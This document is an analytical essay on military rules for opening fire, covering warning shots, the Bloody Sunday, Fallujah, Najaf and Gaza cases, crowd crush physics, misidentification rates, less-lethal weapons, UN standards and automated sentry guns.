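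Its words about sufficient time are hard to reconcile with a line at 120 metres and traffic at 80 km/h. Soldiers at such a checkpoint could always say truthfully that they had no time for a proper warning. If that were a sufficient excuse, an army could avoid the duty to warn by laying out its checkpoints badly. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar argument in 1995, after British soldiers shot three IRA members in Gibraltar. It accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to fire, but held the United Kingdom responsible because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. By the same reasoning, whoever chose where to put the line should be held responsible for that choice.

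No one has good figures on how many lives warning shots save. Armies record the people they hit, but a driver who hears a shot and brakes leaves no casualty to record, and nobody can tell whether a flashing light would have stopped him too. The distance at which a warning shot comes too late can be calculated. If soldiers will fire to kill at 50 metres, a driver doing 80 km/h must hear the warning shot while he is at least 130 metres from them. At 30 km/h, about 72 metres is enough. A later shot doesn't give him time to stop, and it adds the danger of a stray round.

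Even an early shot can be misunderstood, because the driver has to work out who fired it and at whom. On a road where insurgents attack traffic, speeding up is a sensible response to gunfire, but the soldiers may take it as proof of hostile intent. Troops further along the road may also think the shot is an attack on them. Chiarelli was testing rifle-mounted lasers in 2006 partly for these reasons. Soldiers can use a bright light to get a driver's attention without firing towards him, but he still has to work out what to do next, and a strong beam can harm his eyes. Neither a light nor a shot works well when each person could think it was meant for someone else, as in heavy traffic or a crowd.

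## What happened when troops faced crowds

When soldiers kill people in a crowd, there are three broad explanations, each calling for a different remedy. The soldiers may have broken their rule on opening fire, in which case the army needs better discipline and perhaps a trial. They may have followed the rule and killed people anyway, for example because they mistook a stone for a bomb, and then better equipment or planning might help. Or the rule may have let them shoot people it should have protected, in which case the rule has to change. More than one explanation can apply to the same incident.

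### Londonderry, January 1972

On 30 January 1972 thousands of people marched through Londonderry, Northern Ireland, to protest against the internment of suspected terrorists without trial. The government had banned marches, and soldiers had put up barriers to keep this one out of the city centre. Some of the crowd threw stones at the soldiers, who responded at one barrier with rubber bullets and a water cannon. In *Principal Conclusions and Overall Assessment of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry*, Saville, Hoyt and Toohey (2010), the three judges who held the public inquiry, found that response proportionate.

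Every soldier in Northern Ireland carried instructions known as the Yellow Card. It told soldiers to use the minimum force necessary, to fire only aimed shots, and normally to warn people that they would fire if not obeyed. They could skip the warning if they were under fire and giving one was impractical, or if delay could lead to death or serious injury. In those cases, they could shoot only someone who was using or seemed about to use a firearm, which the card defined to include nail bombs.

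Shortly after four o'clock Lieutenant Colonel Derek Wilford sent a company of paratroopers in vehicles into the Bogside, a district that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) dominated. His brigadier had authorised a smaller arrest operation and forbidden a chase down the main street. People ran from the vehicles. An officer whom the inquiry called Lieutenant N then fired two shots over the heads of people in an alleyway, some of whom were throwing stones. He fired a third shot soon afterwards.

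His shots hit only buildings, but they were the first rifle shots since the soldiers had entered the Bogside. According to Saville and colleagues, other soldiers thought they meant that paramilitaries were attacking or that a comrade was responding to an attack. Echoes from the city walls made it hard to tell who was firing. In about ten minutes the paratroopers killed or fatally wounded 13 people. Amnesty International's *Bloody Sunday inquiry vindicates the innocence of victims* reports that another 14 were wounded, one of whom later died.

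The soldiers gave no warning before they shot any of these people. All but one of those responsible said they had fired at gunmen or bombers. The inquiry rejected this and found that none of the casualties had posed a threat of death or serious injury. One of the dead, 17-year-old Gerald Donaghey, probably had nail bombs in his pockets, but he was running away and the bombs were not the reason he was shot at.

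An earlier inquiry under Lord Widgery reached a conclusion much more favourable to the soldiers in 1972. CAIN's *Bloody Sunday and the Report of the Widgery Tribunal* quotes his finding that soldiers who identified gunmen had fired in accordance with the Yellow Card, although some of the shooting "bordered on the reckless". He added that each soldier was his own judge of whether he had identified a gunman. The Irish government objected that soldiers do not get to interpret their own rules. If they did, almost any shooting would comply with the card if the soldier said he had seen a weapon.

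Most of the shootings broke the rule. Saville and colleagues thought many soldiers believed a battle had started and lost their self-control, while others fired without believing that anyone was a threat, or without caring whether anyone was. A soldier's belief that there were gunmen somewhere in the district did not give him reason to think that a particular boy was one of them.

The most likely exception came before the company drove in, when two soldiers in a derelict building wounded 15-year-old Damien Donaghey. He had been throwing stones, and they may have honestly believed he was about to throw a nail bomb, in which case they could have shot an unarmed boy without breaking the card's rules.

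There is little sign that the card itself was too permissive. Weeks earlier, Major General Robert Ford had considered a policy that would have been, writing that the minimum force needed against the city's rioters was to shoot selected ringleaders after clear warnings. The inquiry was surprised that a general would seriously consider this, but was sure that nobody had adopted the idea.

### The trial of Soldier F

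In October 2025 a court in Belfast acquitted a former paratrooper, Soldier F, of two murders and five attempted murders on Bloody Sunday in 1972. He was the only British soldier tried over the killings, according to ICTJ's *British Ex-Soldier Acquitted of Murder in 1972 Bloody Sunday Massacre* (2025).

The Judicial Communications Office's *Court Finds Solder F Not Guilty* (2025) reports that the judge did not accept that the shootings were lawful. He was satisfied that soldiers had shot unarmed people who were running away across a residential courtyard, and that the soldiers had neither needed to defend themselves nor thought they did. He said the soldiers had "totally lost all sense of military discipline". But the law does not recognise collective guilt, so the prosecution had to prove what Soldier F himself had done.

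The only evidence of that came from statements two of his comrades had made decades earlier. Both men had lied in saying the victims were armed. They also had a motive to say F had fired too, because their claim of self-defence would have looked weaker if he had seen no need to shoot. The defence could not cross-examine them. Any statements F had made to the military police or the two inquiries were inadmissible against him.

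The verdict is therefore consistent with the Saville report, because Saville and colleagues could not say for certain who had shot whom in the courtyard either. They were sure that F had killed three other people that afternoon, but the charges did not cover those deaths. Everyone who has examined the courtyard shootings since 2010 agrees that soldiers broke the rule there, but no one has been punished.

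### Fallujah, April 2003

In late April 2003 about 150 American paratroopers moved into a primary school in Fallujah, west of Baghdad. Residents wanted them out before lessons resumed on 29 April. According to Human Rights Watch's *Violent Response*, the soldiers had agreed to leave and had packed their bags by 28 April.

On the evening of Saddam Hussein's birthday, demonstrators gathered outside the American headquarters on the main street. An officer drove up and down with a loudspeaker, warning in Arabic that firing weapons could be treated as a hostile act and met with deadly force. When people threw stones, the troops fired a warning shot over them and the crowd scattered. But one demonstrator took the shot for an attack, and at ten o'clock between 100 and 250 people marched on the school.

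The soldiers there called their rule the "seven S's": shout, shove, smoke, spray, show, strike and shoot. They had no tear gas to spray and too few translators to shout warnings. They threw a smoke canister, which may have had no effect because it was dark, and then fired flares. The loudspeaker had warned people not to fire guns, so an unarmed marcher who heard this had no reason to think approaching the school would get him shot.

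What happened next is in dispute.

| | American account | Iraqi witnesses | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fired first | Gunmen in the crowd and behind a taxi | The soldiers; other shooting was far away and into the air | No conclusive bullet damage on the school |
| For how long | 30 seconds to a minute | About ten minutes | Matching accounts of three brothers hit at different moments |
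| At whom | Seven gunmen, with "precision" fire | The crowd and people helping the wounded | Marks of more than 100 rounds on the houses opposite, many of them in clusters |
| The taxi | It was rolling along the street, with gunmen behind it | Its driver was backing out to take his brother to hospital | All the bullets that hit it came from the rear |

The hospital's director counted 17 dead and 75 wounded. The soldiers said they had aimed at seven people. Even if all seven were gunmen and died, at least ten other people were killed. The brigade's commander, Colonel Arnold Bray, suggested that ricochets or Iraqi gunfire had killed some of them.

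The lack of bullet marks on the school walls weakens the American account but does not refute it. Gunmen shooting up at a roof in the dark could easily have missed the building, and soldiers said they heard bullets snap past. Human Rights Watch accepted that provocateurs might have fired. The taxi is stronger evidence against the American account, because the direction of the bullets fits the driver's story and contradicts the soldiers' version.

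Two days later people protested again, and some threw stones at a passing American convoy. One stone hit a soldier in the head. Soldiers in the leading vehicle fired a warning shot into the air, and then soldiers in the rear vehicle opened fire with a machine gun. Three people died and 16 were wounded. One of the wounded said he had heard a shot and left the demonstration, and that someone in a later vehicle then shot him from behind. The army again said it had come under fire, but the investigators again found no clear evidence of this.

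If gunmen did attack the school, the soldiers were entitled to shoot back. If the soldiers mistook distant shots for an attack, they may still have been within the American rules. In either case, they had some basis for opening fire, though bystanders died. But if, as witnesses said, they kept shooting at people who were carrying away the wounded, they broke the rules. The evidence is consistent with soldiers who really feared an attack and then fired far too much, but it doesn't rule out something worse.

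Human Rights Watch put much of the blame on the officials who had sent soldiers straight from combat to police a town without the training or equipment for it. An occupying army that controls demonstrations has to meet the law-enforcement standard. The army held a commander's inquiry but had not released the results when Human Rights Watch published its own findings that June.

### Najaf, three weeks earlier

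Another American unit had met an angry crowd in Najaf in early April. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Hughes was leading his soldiers to meet a senior Shia cleric near the Mosque of Ali, one of the holiest Shia sites. The cleric had invited him but apparently had not told the townspeople, according to The State Press (2003). About 200 people blocked the street because they thought the soldiers were going to the mosque, Dawn reported from television footage.

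The soldiers had reasons to be nervous. A sniper had fired on an American convoy for the second day in a row. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Troops Back Off at Shrine* reports that American officials had also accused Iraqi forces of shooting from inside the mosque.

Hughes told his men to smile, to point their weapons away from the crowd and to "take a knee". The crowd grew calmer, and he ordered the soldiers to withdraw. Nobody was shot. He later told CBS News that if anyone had fired a round into the air, "there was going to be some sort of massacre".

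The American rules did not require him to leave. Withdrawing worked partly because the crowd feared that soldiers would enter the mosque. He also lost little by leaving, since the meeting could wait. To withdraw, the company in the Fallujah school would have had to abandon its base at night, with gunfire nearby, although it was going to leave in the morning anyway.

### The Gaza fence, 2018–2019

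On 30 March 2018 Palestinians in Gaza began weekly demonstrations along the fence with Israel, demanding that refugees be allowed to return and that Israel lift its blockade. Some threw stones or petrol bombs, burned tyres or tried to break through the fence, while many others stayed well back.

A commission set up by the UN Human Rights Council investigated the killing of 189 Palestinians up to the end of that year (NewsDay, 2019). It found that Israeli forces had killed 183 of them with live ammunition, and that 35 of the dead were children. Live ammunition wounded another 6,106 people, an average of about 150 a week.

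Israel keeps its full rules on opening fire secret, but the government described them to the High Court when human rights groups challenged them in *Yesh Din v. IDF Chief of General Staff*. Soldiers had to use warnings and non-lethal means first. If these failed and a violent crowd created an imminent danger, soldiers could, as a last resort, fire at the legs of "main rioters" or "main inciters". On 24 May 2018 the court unanimously dismissed the challenge. It accepted that rules of this kind were lawful, but did not decide whether soldiers had followed them in particular shootings.

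Santiago Canton, the chair of the UN commission, said that Israel had to remove the provision on inciters because it conflicted with international law, according to The Globe Post. The commission held the snipers and their commanders responsible, as well as the people who drafted and approved the rules, according to a commentary from the Israeli research institute INSS.

Under the law-enforcement standard, soldiers may shoot a person only if that person's own conduct is dangerous. The Israeli rule let soldiers treat the danger from a whole crowd as a reason to shoot one person in it, who might only be urging others forward. This is close to what General Ford proposed in 1972, except that Israeli soldiers were supposed to aim at the legs.

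The best argument for the Israeli rule is that it could save lives. If hundreds of people broke through the fence and ran towards a village, soldiers might feel they had to shoot many of them, and wounding one leader early could prevent that. But the argument holds only if such shots are rare, and it is very hard to believe that they were a last resort 150 times a week for nine months. Bullets aimed at legs can also kill, so a soldier could obey the rule exactly and still kill someone.

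Some of the shootings would have broken the rule as Israel described it. The commission found reasonable grounds to believe that snipers had shot at children, medics and journalists who were clearly recognisable as such. In 2019 an Israeli military court sentenced a soldier to 30 days of military labour for firing without permission at a teenager, Othman Hillis, who died.

The UN commission of inquiry on the 2018 Gaza protests thought only two of the incidents it examined might have justified live fire. Its chair said some of the violations might be war crimes or crimes against humanity (United Nations, *The UN Independent Commission of Inquiry on the 2018 Gaza protests*, 2019). Israel's acting foreign minister, Israel Katz, rejected the report as "hostile, mendacious and biased". The commission interviewed or heard from 325 people and reviewed more than 8,000 documents. Israel did not cooperate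 or let it into Gaza, so the commission had little direct evidence of what individual snipers saw or what their commanders told them.

### Food distribution sites in Gaza, 2025

In late May 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private organisation with American backing, began handing out food at a few sites in areas that Israeli troops controlled. Hungry people often arrived before a site opened and had to pass close to soldiers.

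Israeli officers and soldiers told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that commanders had ordered troops to fire at these crowds to drive them away, even when the crowds clearly posed no threat (Hasson, Kubovich and Peleg, 2025, *‘It’s a Killing Field’*). One soldier said that between one and five people had died every day where he was stationed (quoted in GDN Online, *Soldiers ‘ordered to shoot unarmed Palestinians waiting at aid centre’*). He said the troops had no tear gas and used machine guns, grenade launchers and mortars. The shooting stopped when the site opened, he said, and people knew they could approach.

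If this is accurate, the soldiers used lethal weapons to signal that the site was closed. That reverses the graduated sequence, because people learned of the order from the gunfire.

The UN human rights office recorded at least 1,760 people killed while seeking food between 27 May and 13 August 2025, and attributed most of the killings to the Israeli military. It placed 994 of the deaths near the foundation's sites and 766 along the routes of aid convoys. Across four sites, 994 deaths in 79 days is about three per site per day, which is in the range the soldier gave. This makes his numbers believable, though it doesn't prove his account of the orders.

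The foundation called the UN's figures false and misleading, and denied that deadly shootings had happened at its sites. This denial conflicts with the UN's figures less than it seems to, because the UN counted deaths near the sites and on the way to them. The foundation did not control the soldiers on those routes, but it chose sites that people could reach only by walking past the soldiers.

Hasson and colleagues report that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Katz, by then defence minister, called the newspaper's claims "blood libels". The army denied telling its forces to shoot deliberately at civilians. Days later it acknowledged that civilians had been harmed near the sites and said it had given troops new instructions. Military prosecutors had called for a review of possible war crimes, and Human Rights Watch concluded in August that the killings were war crimes. The foundation shut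 down in November.

The army says its orders forbade these shootings, but the soldiers say their commanders ordered them. Both could be true if officers near the sites gave orders that contradicted the army's written ones. A soldier who fired would then have obeyed his commander but broken the army's rule. Only the orders themselves, with a record of who gave them, could show how high in the chain of command the contradiction began.

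### What five cases can show

These cases cannot show how often encounters between troops and crowds end in killing. Four of them are well known because many people died. Nobody died at Najaf, which is known because television crews happened to be filming. Nobody holds an inquiry when a platoon watches a crowd until it goes home. Najaf is also poor evidence that kneeling usually works, because other commanders may have tried something similar and lost a soldier, and those incidents would appear in the records as attacks.

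The investigators also had very different access to the soldiers' side of the story.

| Event | Deaths | Evidence from the troops |
|---|---|---|
| Londonderry | 13 on the day | Testimony to two public inquiries |
| Fallujah | 17 on 28 April, 3 on 30 April | Interviews with three soldiers and two commanders |
| Najaf | None | Television footage and the commander's own account |
| Gaza fence | 189 in 2018 | Public statements, without Israel's cooperation |
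| Gaza food sites | At least 1,760 by mid-August, including convoy routes | Accounts given to a newspaper |

Londonderry may look like the clearest case of soldiers breaking a rule partly because an inquiry had years to question them. Until 2010, the official view was that they had mostly followed the rule. A full investigation of Fallujah or Gaza could also make rule-breaking a more or less likely explanation for what happened there.

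In Londonderry, a second company from the same battalion followed the first into the Bogside on foot, carrying the same Yellow Card, and did not fire a shot. The soldiers with the water cannon also had the same card. The companies took different routes and met different people, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but it shows that the card's wording alone cannot explain why the first company killed 13 people.

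A warning shot in Fallujah dispersed a crowd for a while, one in Londonderry helped convince soldiers that they were in a battle, and one from the convoy came just before a machine gun opened fire. These three cases show that a shot over people's heads can do harm even if it hits nobody, but they are too few to show how often warning shots make things worse.

Stricter rules for opening fire would probably have saved few people in Londonderry, where soldiers ignored the fairly strict ones they had. At the Gaza fence, better discipline could have stopped soldiers from shooting medics, but not from shooting people the rules let them target as inciters. Five cases are too few to tell whether the more common problem is poor discipline or permissive rules.

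## Why graduated rules fail in crowds

Even disciplined soldiers with a strict rule can kill harmless people in a crowd, because a graduated sequence is suited to one stranger or one car. It works only if four things are true of the person in front of the soldiers:

- He notices the warning and knows it is meant for him.
- He understands what he has to do.
- He is able to do it.
- He will do it unless he means harm.

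In a crowd, each of these will be false for some people, and the soldiers cannot tell which people those are.

### Who gets the message

A shout that measures 90 decibels at one metre drops to about 70 at ten metres. If a crowd is chanting at 80 decibels, the chanting is louder than the shout for anyone more than about three metres from the person shouting. A loudspeaker carries further, but it only helps if the warning is in a language the crowd understands. Only the front rows can see a hand signal or a raised rifle. Everyone hears a warning shot, but most people can't tell who fired it, at whom, or which way they should go.

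Suppose soldiers order 5,000 people to leave. Nine in ten hear the order, nine in ten of those understand it, nine in ten of those can move, and nine in ten of those are willing to. Only about 66 per cent leave, and some 1,700 people are still there. If ten of them are armed, a person who stays has a 0.6 per cent chance of being one of the ten. Soldiers can therefore infer almost nothing about someone in a crowd from disobedience, which is weak evidence even about a driver.

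Even people who understand a threat may come forward. A father whose children have not eaten for two days may accept some risk of being shot to reach a food site, as many people in Gaza apparently did in 2025. Frightened people also run from gunfire, and they will run towards the soldiers if the nearest open street leads past them.

### When people cannot stop

In January 2006 pilgrims died in a crush at Mina, near Mecca, during the hajj. Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, in *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, used software to track people on video of the area in front of the Jamarat Bridge. The crowd flowed smoothly until 11:53, when it began to stop and start in waves. At 12:19 people were packed so tightly that the crowd pushed them in random directions. Some stumbled, and the people behind them, unable to stop, trampled anyone who did not get up quickly enough.

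*Crowd turbulence* (2007) reports that people partly lose control of their own movement at local densities of about seven people per square metre. Helbing and colleagues found that the tightest spots were about twice as dense as the average, so a crowd averaging 3.5 people per square metre could contain pockets that dense. They also found that once local density passed six people per square metre, the flow fell to a third or less. More people then arrived than could leave, which packed the crowd even tighter.

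To soldiers at a gate, the front row of such a crowd looks like people advancing on them despite raised rifles. A warning shot may make things worse, because the people in front try to turn back while those further away, who have not seen the rifles, keep walking.

Officers who think a crowd is panicking or rioting may also choose the wrong response. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) points out that the idea of mass panic can seem to justify tear gas or police cordons. If the danger is overcrowding, a cordon blocks the exits and gas gives people another reason to push.

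Most protests are far less dense than this, and *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) notes that even dense crowds mostly disperse without an accident. Someone standing in an open field near the Gaza fence could usually walk away. The loss of control matters at gates, in narrow streets and in queues for food, places where soldiers often stand guard.

People who can control their own steps still need time to leave:

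Time to clear = number of people ÷ (total width of the exits × people per metre per second)

At Mina the stop-and-go waves began when the flow fell below 0.8 people per metre of width per second. At that rate, 5,000 people need about 21 minutes to leave through one street five metres wide. Four such streets would cut this to about five minutes. If soldiers give the crowd 30 seconds to disperse with only one street open, about 120 people will have left when the time runs out.

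### Ten armed people among five thousand

Suppose 10 people in a crowd of 5,000 are carrying guns. The soldiers, or their cameras, detect 95 per cent of the armed people and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the unarmed people, perhaps because they are holding a phone, a crutch or a flagpole. Both rates are optimistic for anyone scanning a moving crowd.

The soldiers will flag about 9.5 armed people and 50 unarmed ones, so roughly five in six of the people they flag will be unarmed, even though the method sounds 95 per cent accurate.

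| Case | Armed people flagged | Unarmed people flagged | Share of flagged who are unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |
| Perfect detection of armed people | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| False alarms cut to 0.1% | 9.5 | 5 | 34% |
| 10 armed people in a crowd of 500 | 9.5 | 5 | 34% |
| A second, independent check on everyone flagged | 9 | 0.5 | 5% |

Detecting more of the real guns hardly helps, because nearly all the errors are false alarms about the 4,990 unarmed people. A second check helps most, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it repeats half of the first check's false alarms, about 73 per cent of the people still flagged are unarmed.

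A crowd also stays for hours. If the soldiers scan it six times and their mistakes are independent, they will wrongly flag about 290 different people.

Carrying a gun does not make someone a threat, either. UNODC, the United Nations crime office, says it is unsettled in international law whether an assembly stops being peaceful when many participants carry weapons for self-defence or ceremony. If two of the ten gunmen intend to shoot, about one in 31 of the people flagged is dangerous. The soldiers can identify threats much more accurately by watching what people do, because far fewer harmless people level a rifle at someone than carry something that looks like one, but once someone levels a rifle, the soldiers have very little time left.

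### Shots that set off more shots

A soldier may mistake a comrade's warning shot for an attack, as paratroopers did in Londonderry, and then fire too. The tendency to shoot because others are shooting is called contagious fire. In *An Experimental Test of the Contagious Fire Thesis in Policing*, Decarlo, Dlugolenski and Myers (2024) ran a randomised experiment with 169 police officers from four American states. In one group, fellow officers working with the researchers fired simulated shots during the scenario. Participants in that group were over 11 times more likely to fire than those in the other group, and fired about 72 per cent more rounds.

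The first figure is probably an odds ratio, because an elevenfold rise in the share of officers who fired should have raised the number of rounds by much more than 72 per cent. A rise in that share from 55 to 93 per cent, for example, would multiply the odds by about 11. That is still a very large effect, but the participants were police officers in a simulation, so the experiment does not show how strongly soldiers facing a real crowd would react.

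Whether the firing spreads depends on how many people are close enough to react and how likely each is to fire. If one shot has a 4 per cent chance of making each of 20 nearby soldiers fire, it produces 0.8 further shooters on average, and the firing tends to die out. At 10 per cent the average is two, and each of them may set off others.

A death is also more likely when more officers fire. *The Killing Cascade*, Nix and Adams's study of 3,715 police shootings in Texas and California, found that each additional officer who fired was associated with an increase of about 3 percentage points in the chance that the person shot would die. The number of wounds accounted for about 45 per cent of this association. Part of it may arise because more officers fire in the most dangerous encounters. The people in this study were the ones the police meant to shoot, but in a crowd the extra rounds can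 hit anyone.

### Where the bullets go

A shot that misses its target in a crowd is likely to hit someone else, whereas a shot that misses a car usually hits the road. Suppose a soldier fires level into a very sparse crowd, with one person per ten square metres, and misses. If people stand at random and are 45 centimetres wide, the bullet has about a 59 per cent chance of hitting someone within the next 20 metres. With two people per square metre, it is almost certain to hit someone. A rifle bullet can also pass through the target and hit a person behind him.

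Firing upwards moves the danger to wherever the bullet lands. According to *New Year's Eve Injuries Caused by Celebratory Gunfire*, a report by the American public health agency CDC, falling bullets can reach more than 200 feet a second, which is fast enough to penetrate a skull. CDC counted 19 probable injuries from celebratory gunfire in Puerto Rico over two days around New Year 2004, including one death. The head was the most common site of injury. CDC could not confirm in every case that the bullet had fallen from the sky, and the injury count from a holiday with heavy shooting is weak evidence of the risk from a single warning shot. But *The incidence, pattern and outcome of stray bullet injuries*, a study by surgeons in Pakistan, lists firing in the air to control an aggressive procession among the causes of such injuries.

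### How force unites a crowd

Soldiers and police have often seen crowds as irrational and easily led, and have therefore taken violence by a few people as a warning about the whole crowd. Reicher, Stott and colleagues (2004), in *An integrated approach to crowd psychology and public order policing*, argue that this view is wrong and can cause the violence it predicts.

In their account, a crowd usually contains several groups with different aims. A few people may have come to fight, while most have come to march, watch or collect food. When the police respond to the few by using force against everybody, the peaceful majority has a reason to see the police as hostile and illegitimate. People who had opposed violence now have something in common with those who advocated it, and may side with them. The police then see that the crowd has turned on them and conclude that they were right to use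 force.

The reverse can also happen. *Knowledge-based public order policing* (Reicher et al., 2007) argues that police who help a crowd do the lawful things it came for can lead it to restrain the violent groups within it. The paper cites the Euro 2004 football championship as an example of how well this can work.

The N8 Research Partnership, a group of universities in the north of England, describes this as the leading psychological theory of riots and says that UK national guidance has adopted it. Police practice has been slower to change. *Crowd psychology, public order police training and the policing of football crowds* (Hoggett and Stott, 2010) found that British police training still relied on the older view of crowds, and that this encouraged officers to use force without distinguishing between people.

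The evidence comes mostly from football matches and protests where the police had batons and shields. It is a weaker guide to what happens when soldiers open fire, because people who would stand up to a baton charge may run from bullets. Shooting can clear a street, but in Fallujah people were protesting again two days after the deaths at the school, so commanders may be wrong to judge shooting only by how quickly it scatters a crowd.

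Restraint may not be enough where people already distrust the authorities. Reicher told The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, that police in Ferguson, Missouri, had used indiscriminate force. He thought their longer-term problem might be that they did not reflect the community and had little legitimacy there. A foreign army has the same problem as soon as it arrives.

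### Rubber bullets as a middle step

If shouting does not work, soldiers need something less deadly than live rounds. Rubber and plastic bullets are an option, but they work badly in a crowd.

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*, a 2017 review in *BMJ Open* by Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, combined 26 studies of these weapons. The studies covered 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. The risk of permanent harm depended heavily on where the projectile struck. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 caused permanent blindness, while only 7 of 738 injuries to arms and legs caused permanent disability.

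The death rate of about 3 per cent applies to the people in these studies, not to everyone hit by a rubber bullet, because people who go home with a bruise do not appear in medical studies. One of the 26 studies looked only at people who had died, and it supplied 17 of the 53 deaths. Without it, the rate falls to 1.8 per cent. Other studies also concentrated on severe wounds. Haar and colleagues say their findings do not allow a precise estimate of how common such injuries are.

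These projectiles can kill at close range and are inaccurate from further away. Several of the studies described officers accidentally hitting bystanders and peaceful demonstrators. The instruction to fire from a safe distance at one person's legs therefore often requires more accuracy than the weapon has, especially when the person is moving among others.

Weapons that fire many pellets at once are worse, because nobody can aim all the pellets at one person. Physicians for Human Rights' *Lethal in Disguise 2* found 2,190 people injured by projectiles in medical literature from 2016 to 2021, of whom at least 12 died and 945 were permanently disabled. Metal birdshot, a hunting ammunition, caused 82 per cent of the injuries. Rubber pellets can also blind people. In *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, Fierz (2024) counted 36 known eye injuries from them in that country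 since 1980.

Tear gas and water cannon affect everyone nearby, including people who are trying to leave. Physicians for Human Rights found at least 14 deaths from tear gas in recent medical literature, all caused by the impact of the canister. Even so, live ammunition is not a better choice. The soldiers at the school in Fallujah had no tear gas, and it might have saved lives there because the crowd was outdoors and had streets to leave by.

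### Rules written for crowds

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) cover crowds in Principles 12 to 14. Principle 14 lets officers use firearms to disperse a violent assembly only under the conditions that apply to shooting anyone, so they may not shoot someone merely for being part of a violent crowd.

In 2020, the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, added detail in General Comment 37. Its comments are authoritative interpretations of the treaty but do not bind governments by themselves. Together, the two texts set limits that depend on what people in the crowd are doing.

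| Situation | What the two texts allow |
|---|---|
| The crowd is peaceful | No force in the ordinary case; dispersal only exceptionally, for example if it causes serious and sustained disruption, and on an authorised official's order |
| It is unlawful but not violent | Officers avoid force, or use the minimum if they cannot |
| Some people in it are violent | Force aimed as far as possible at those people; tear gas and water cannon only as a last resort, after a spoken warning and enough time to leave |
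| Someone is about to kill or seriously injure | Firearms against that person, if nothing milder will work |

General Comment 37 also says that officers must never fire indiscriminately, use fully automatic fire or use firearms simply to disperse an assembly. It applies the same threshold to rubber-coated metal bullets as to live rounds. It objects to laws that allow officers simply to "shoot for the legs". It says governments should not use the military to police assemblies, except temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, with proper training and under the same rules as the police.

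These texts replace the logic of the graduated sequence. Under them, even if a crowd ignores every order, no one in it comes closer to being shot.

Commanders still have to make graduated rules workable, and distance helps most. Most people can't throw a stone much further than 50 metres, so soldiers 60 metres behind a barrier don't have to decide whether an object in someone's hand is a stone or a bomb. A person who climbs over the barrier and runs at them takes about 12 seconds to arrive, and running at them is much stronger evidence of hostile intent than standing still. But a crowd pressed against a solid barrier can be crushed, so the barrier needs gaps at the sides. A narrow street may not have room for such a barrier, which is a good reason not to base soldiers there.

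Open exits do less harm than any weapon. Before a crowd arrives, a commander can work out how long people would need to leave, and then give them at least that much notice. General Comment 37 allows police to encircle part of a crowd only to deal with actual or imminent violence from that part. If an army surrounds people and then orders them to disperse, they cannot obey.

Commanders can also watch for a crush. Video of the 2010 Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, shows turbulence in the crowd from about 16:34, and people had fallen by around 16:48, according to *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (2012). That left about 14 minutes to open an exit or stop more people from entering. Helbing and colleagues suggest measuring how erratically people are moving as well as crowd density. They say changes based on their findings ensured a safe hajj the following year. One safe year is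 weak evidence, though, since they had also recorded no accident at the same place in 2005.

A rule that soldiers may fire only at an identified individual stops them from shooting people just for being near a threat. They could still identify the wrong person, so the rule should also require them to have seen the dangerous conduct themselves. Hearing another soldier shoot would then never be a reason to shoot. The rule also prohibits warning shots over people's heads, and it should require soldiers to consider who is standing behind the target.

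A named commander should make any decision to disperse the crowd or to use gas or rubber bullets. This slows the decision, which is usually an advantage, and makes one person accountable for it. The commander needs to see the crowd or have a reliable observer who can. Commanders can still give bad orders, and soldiers at the Gaza food sites said theirs had told them to fire. The Basic Principles protect officers who refuse orders that conflict with the Principles, and hold superiors responsible for unlawful orders they give.

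### Troops who cannot wait

Soldiers can object that these rules suit police officers facing students but not troops who may be facing a gunman. If someone in the crowd starts shooting, the soldiers can't ask for permission, shout a warning or wait for a second observer, because one of them may die in the next two seconds. An enemy who knows that soldiers must identify a particular person before firing will hide among people who look like him.

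The rules already allow for most of this. Principle 9 lets officers shoot in defence of themselves or others, and the exceptions in Principle 10 can excuse them from warning first. When a commander reserves the decision to disperse a crowd, officers keep the right to shoot a man who is aiming at them. In an armed conflict, the law of war also allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters in a crowd, subject to proportionality.

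The rules forbid shooting at a crowd just because a gunman is somewhere in it. Doing so would rarely help the soldiers anyway. If they do not know which of 5,000 people is firing, a shot at a random person has a 1 in 5,000 chance of stopping him, and people running in every direction make him harder to find.

In the remaining case, soldiers are taking casualties, cannot see who is shooting and have no cover. The rules then require them to accept a risk that they might reduce by firing widely, if that made the gunman duck. Soldiers may die as a result. Commanders can make this case much rarer by giving the troops cover, a way to withdraw and an observer on a roof, but they have to arrange all three before the crowd arrives.

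## Weapons that warn and fire by themselves

A graduated sequence looks easy to automate because the steps come in a fixed order, a camera can detect someone crossing a line, and a loudspeaker can give the warnings. An automated gun would not panic, and would not fire just because another gun had. But it would apply a bad rule without exception, with no soldier present who might hold fire despite the rule.

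### Sentry guns and turrets

Robotic sentry guns are turrets that detect and track people automatically. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, identified only three models. Samsung completed the SGR-A1 in 2006, and another South Korean company, DODAAM, completed the Super aEgis II in 2010. The Israeli army used the third, Sentry Tech, along the Gaza border. In 2022 Israel installed turrets from the company Smart Shooter in the West Bank for use against crowds.

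| System | What is automatic | What a person does | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | Detecting people and alerting an operator | Warns them over a loudspeaker and decides whether to fire | Whether it could also fire by itself |
| Sentry Tech | Detecting people and alerting an operator | Takes control and decides whether to fire | Whether any border gun can respect the law-enforcement standard |
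| Super aEgis II | Detecting, locking on and challenging; in one mode, everything | In the strictest mode, enters a password and fires by hand | Whether the fully automatic mode would be lawful |
| Smart Shooter turret | Tracking a chosen person and timing the shot | Chooses the person and the munition, and presses the button | Whether soldiers give any warning |

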